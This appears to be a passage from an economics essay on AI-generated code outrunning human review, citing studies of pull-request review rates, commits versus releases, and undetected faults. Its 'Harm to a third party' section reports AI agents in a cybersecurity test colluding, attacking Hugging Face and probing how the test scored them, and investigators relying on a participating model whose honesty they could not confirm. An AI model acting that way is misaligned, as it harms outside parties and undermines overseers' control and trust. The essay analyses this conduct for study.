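In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI, with output measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

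| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer was 2.09 times its earlier level. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer about doubled. If the percentages in the table apply to these totals, then for every 100 earlier pull requests, the number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, and the number without one rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

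The target was a proxy, and developers could have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. By their more cautious method, AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold rise in output per developer, and the rest of the increase follows a company-wide trend. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. These figures also don't measure the value of the extra code.

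Under the principal's arithmetic, people may have reviewed a smaller share of changes because *c* had risen or because *p* was high. Some evidence suggests that *c* had risen. Reviewers had more demands on their time, and AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merging. In April 2026, the company spent $856 per developer on its main AI coding tool, or about $19 per pull request. Half an hour of a reviewer's time could easily cost more than $19.

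There is also evidence for the second. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and the share merged fell only slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. If quality held up, the company was right to review a smaller share. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects that nobody reversed, failures in service and code that is hard to maintain. Safer changes may also have been more likely to get the AI label.

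A third possibility is that the automated reviews were good enough to replace some of the human ones. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the fall came from a change in policy, not from individual decisions by overloaded reviewers.

The multitask model predicts that people will neglect review if their employer counts only merged pull requests. But the median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, and approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. Careful review therefore didn't keep up with output, but there's no sign that the typical reviewer did less of it. People's fixed capacity for review explains this better than a shift of effort away from an unmeasured task.

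Broader data suggest that AI isn't the only cause of less thorough code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that rate barely changed. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines also fell for every kind of code.

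In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code had their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The principal's calculation suggests the opposite, because a maintainer has less reason to be confident in a stranger's work. The strangers' changes may have been simpler, or the projects may have had nobody available to review them.

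These studies measure *c* only indirectly. The time until a change is merged includes time spent waiting, and a count of comments doesn't show how long a reviewer spent reading or how many errors she missed. To measure error rates, researchers could plant known faults in ordinary pull requests and record how many the reviewers find and how long they take.

### From written code to released software

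Much of the extra code doesn't reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (recorded changes to code) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

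The 180% figure for commits includes autonomous agents, which the 30% figure for releases leaves out. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software directly. Without the agents, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort that has to follow it. If the two inputs have equal weight, a simple version is

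$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *X* is the code that arrives from the previous stage, *H* is human effort and *Y* is the output of this stage. Suppose all three start at 1. If *X* doubles and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Catalini and colleagues' model also has human capacity as the scarce input, so it would have predicted a bottleneck. But *H* covers much more than verification. Developers have to decide what to build, test it, polish it and find out whether anyone wants it, so releases might lag behind code even if review took no time. Some developers may also use AI to write experiments they never meant to release.

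Something similar happens after release. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data are consistent with both explanations. If the apps are poor, *p* or the gain from a good output, *G*, has fallen, whereas slow discovery would have little to do with either.

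The company that He and colleagues studied kept merging most of its code and relied more on automated checks. The GitHub developers released a much smaller share of what they wrote, which looks more like the principal's choice to withhold an output.

### Harm to a third party

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had begun to cooperate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*. Many had been given tasks they couldn't complete as instructed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them, and were less concerned with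 stealing the answers.

The agents in this incident expected the grader to check how they had reached their answers. It didn't, and ITWeb reports that, by OpenAI's account, their efforts to satisfy the imagined check did not improve their scores. An economist who knew only the actual scoring rule would have seen nothing for them to gain. Models in which an agent acts on mistaken beliefs fit the incident better, but predicting the attack would have required knowing those beliefs in advance.

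The incident also shows that *L* can fall on a company that had no part in deciding to run the agents. The externality argument describes this situation, but one incident can't confirm that it leads developers to take too few precautions. OpenAI may instead have spent too little because it underestimated the danger, and it bore some of the cost itself. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring.

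The inequality for when to check an output fits this case badly because it assumes that the loss comes from using a bad output, and here the harm happened while the agents were still working. Even if OpenAI had checked every final answer perfectly, the attack would still have happened. To prevent it, OpenAI needed to restrict or monitor what the agents did during the test, which has its own cost. The case is closer to that of the miner with dynamite, whose employer lost far more than the miner gained.

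Finding out what had happened was also difficult. The three investigators decided they didn't have time to read the records by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but Mother Jones reports that they weren't confident they would have detected any.

### Failures that nobody records

All these records leave out the failures that nobody noticed. Suppose a company records 20 serious faults in a year. The true total is 40 if its checks catch half of all faults, but 400 if they catch 5%. If the company then improves its checks, the recorded number may rise even while the real number falls. A flat rate of reversed changes or a low count of incidents is therefore weak evidence about *p* unless the reader also knows the detection rate.

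The gap is probably largest where *c* is high. If the economic models are right, people check least there, so they record few failures and may conclude that the work is safe. They can't tell from observation alone whether it is.

Comparing the findings of two independent reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one finds 20 faults in a program, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 40% of the second reviewer's faults. If she found 40% of all faults, there are 50. Together they found 38, so about 12 remain. But if both tend to miss the same kinds of fault, as two copies of one AI model might, the estimate will be too low. Reviewing a random sample, as in the solver-auditor game, would avoid that problem if the reviews were reliable, but a small sample would probably contain none of the rare faults that cause the largest losses.
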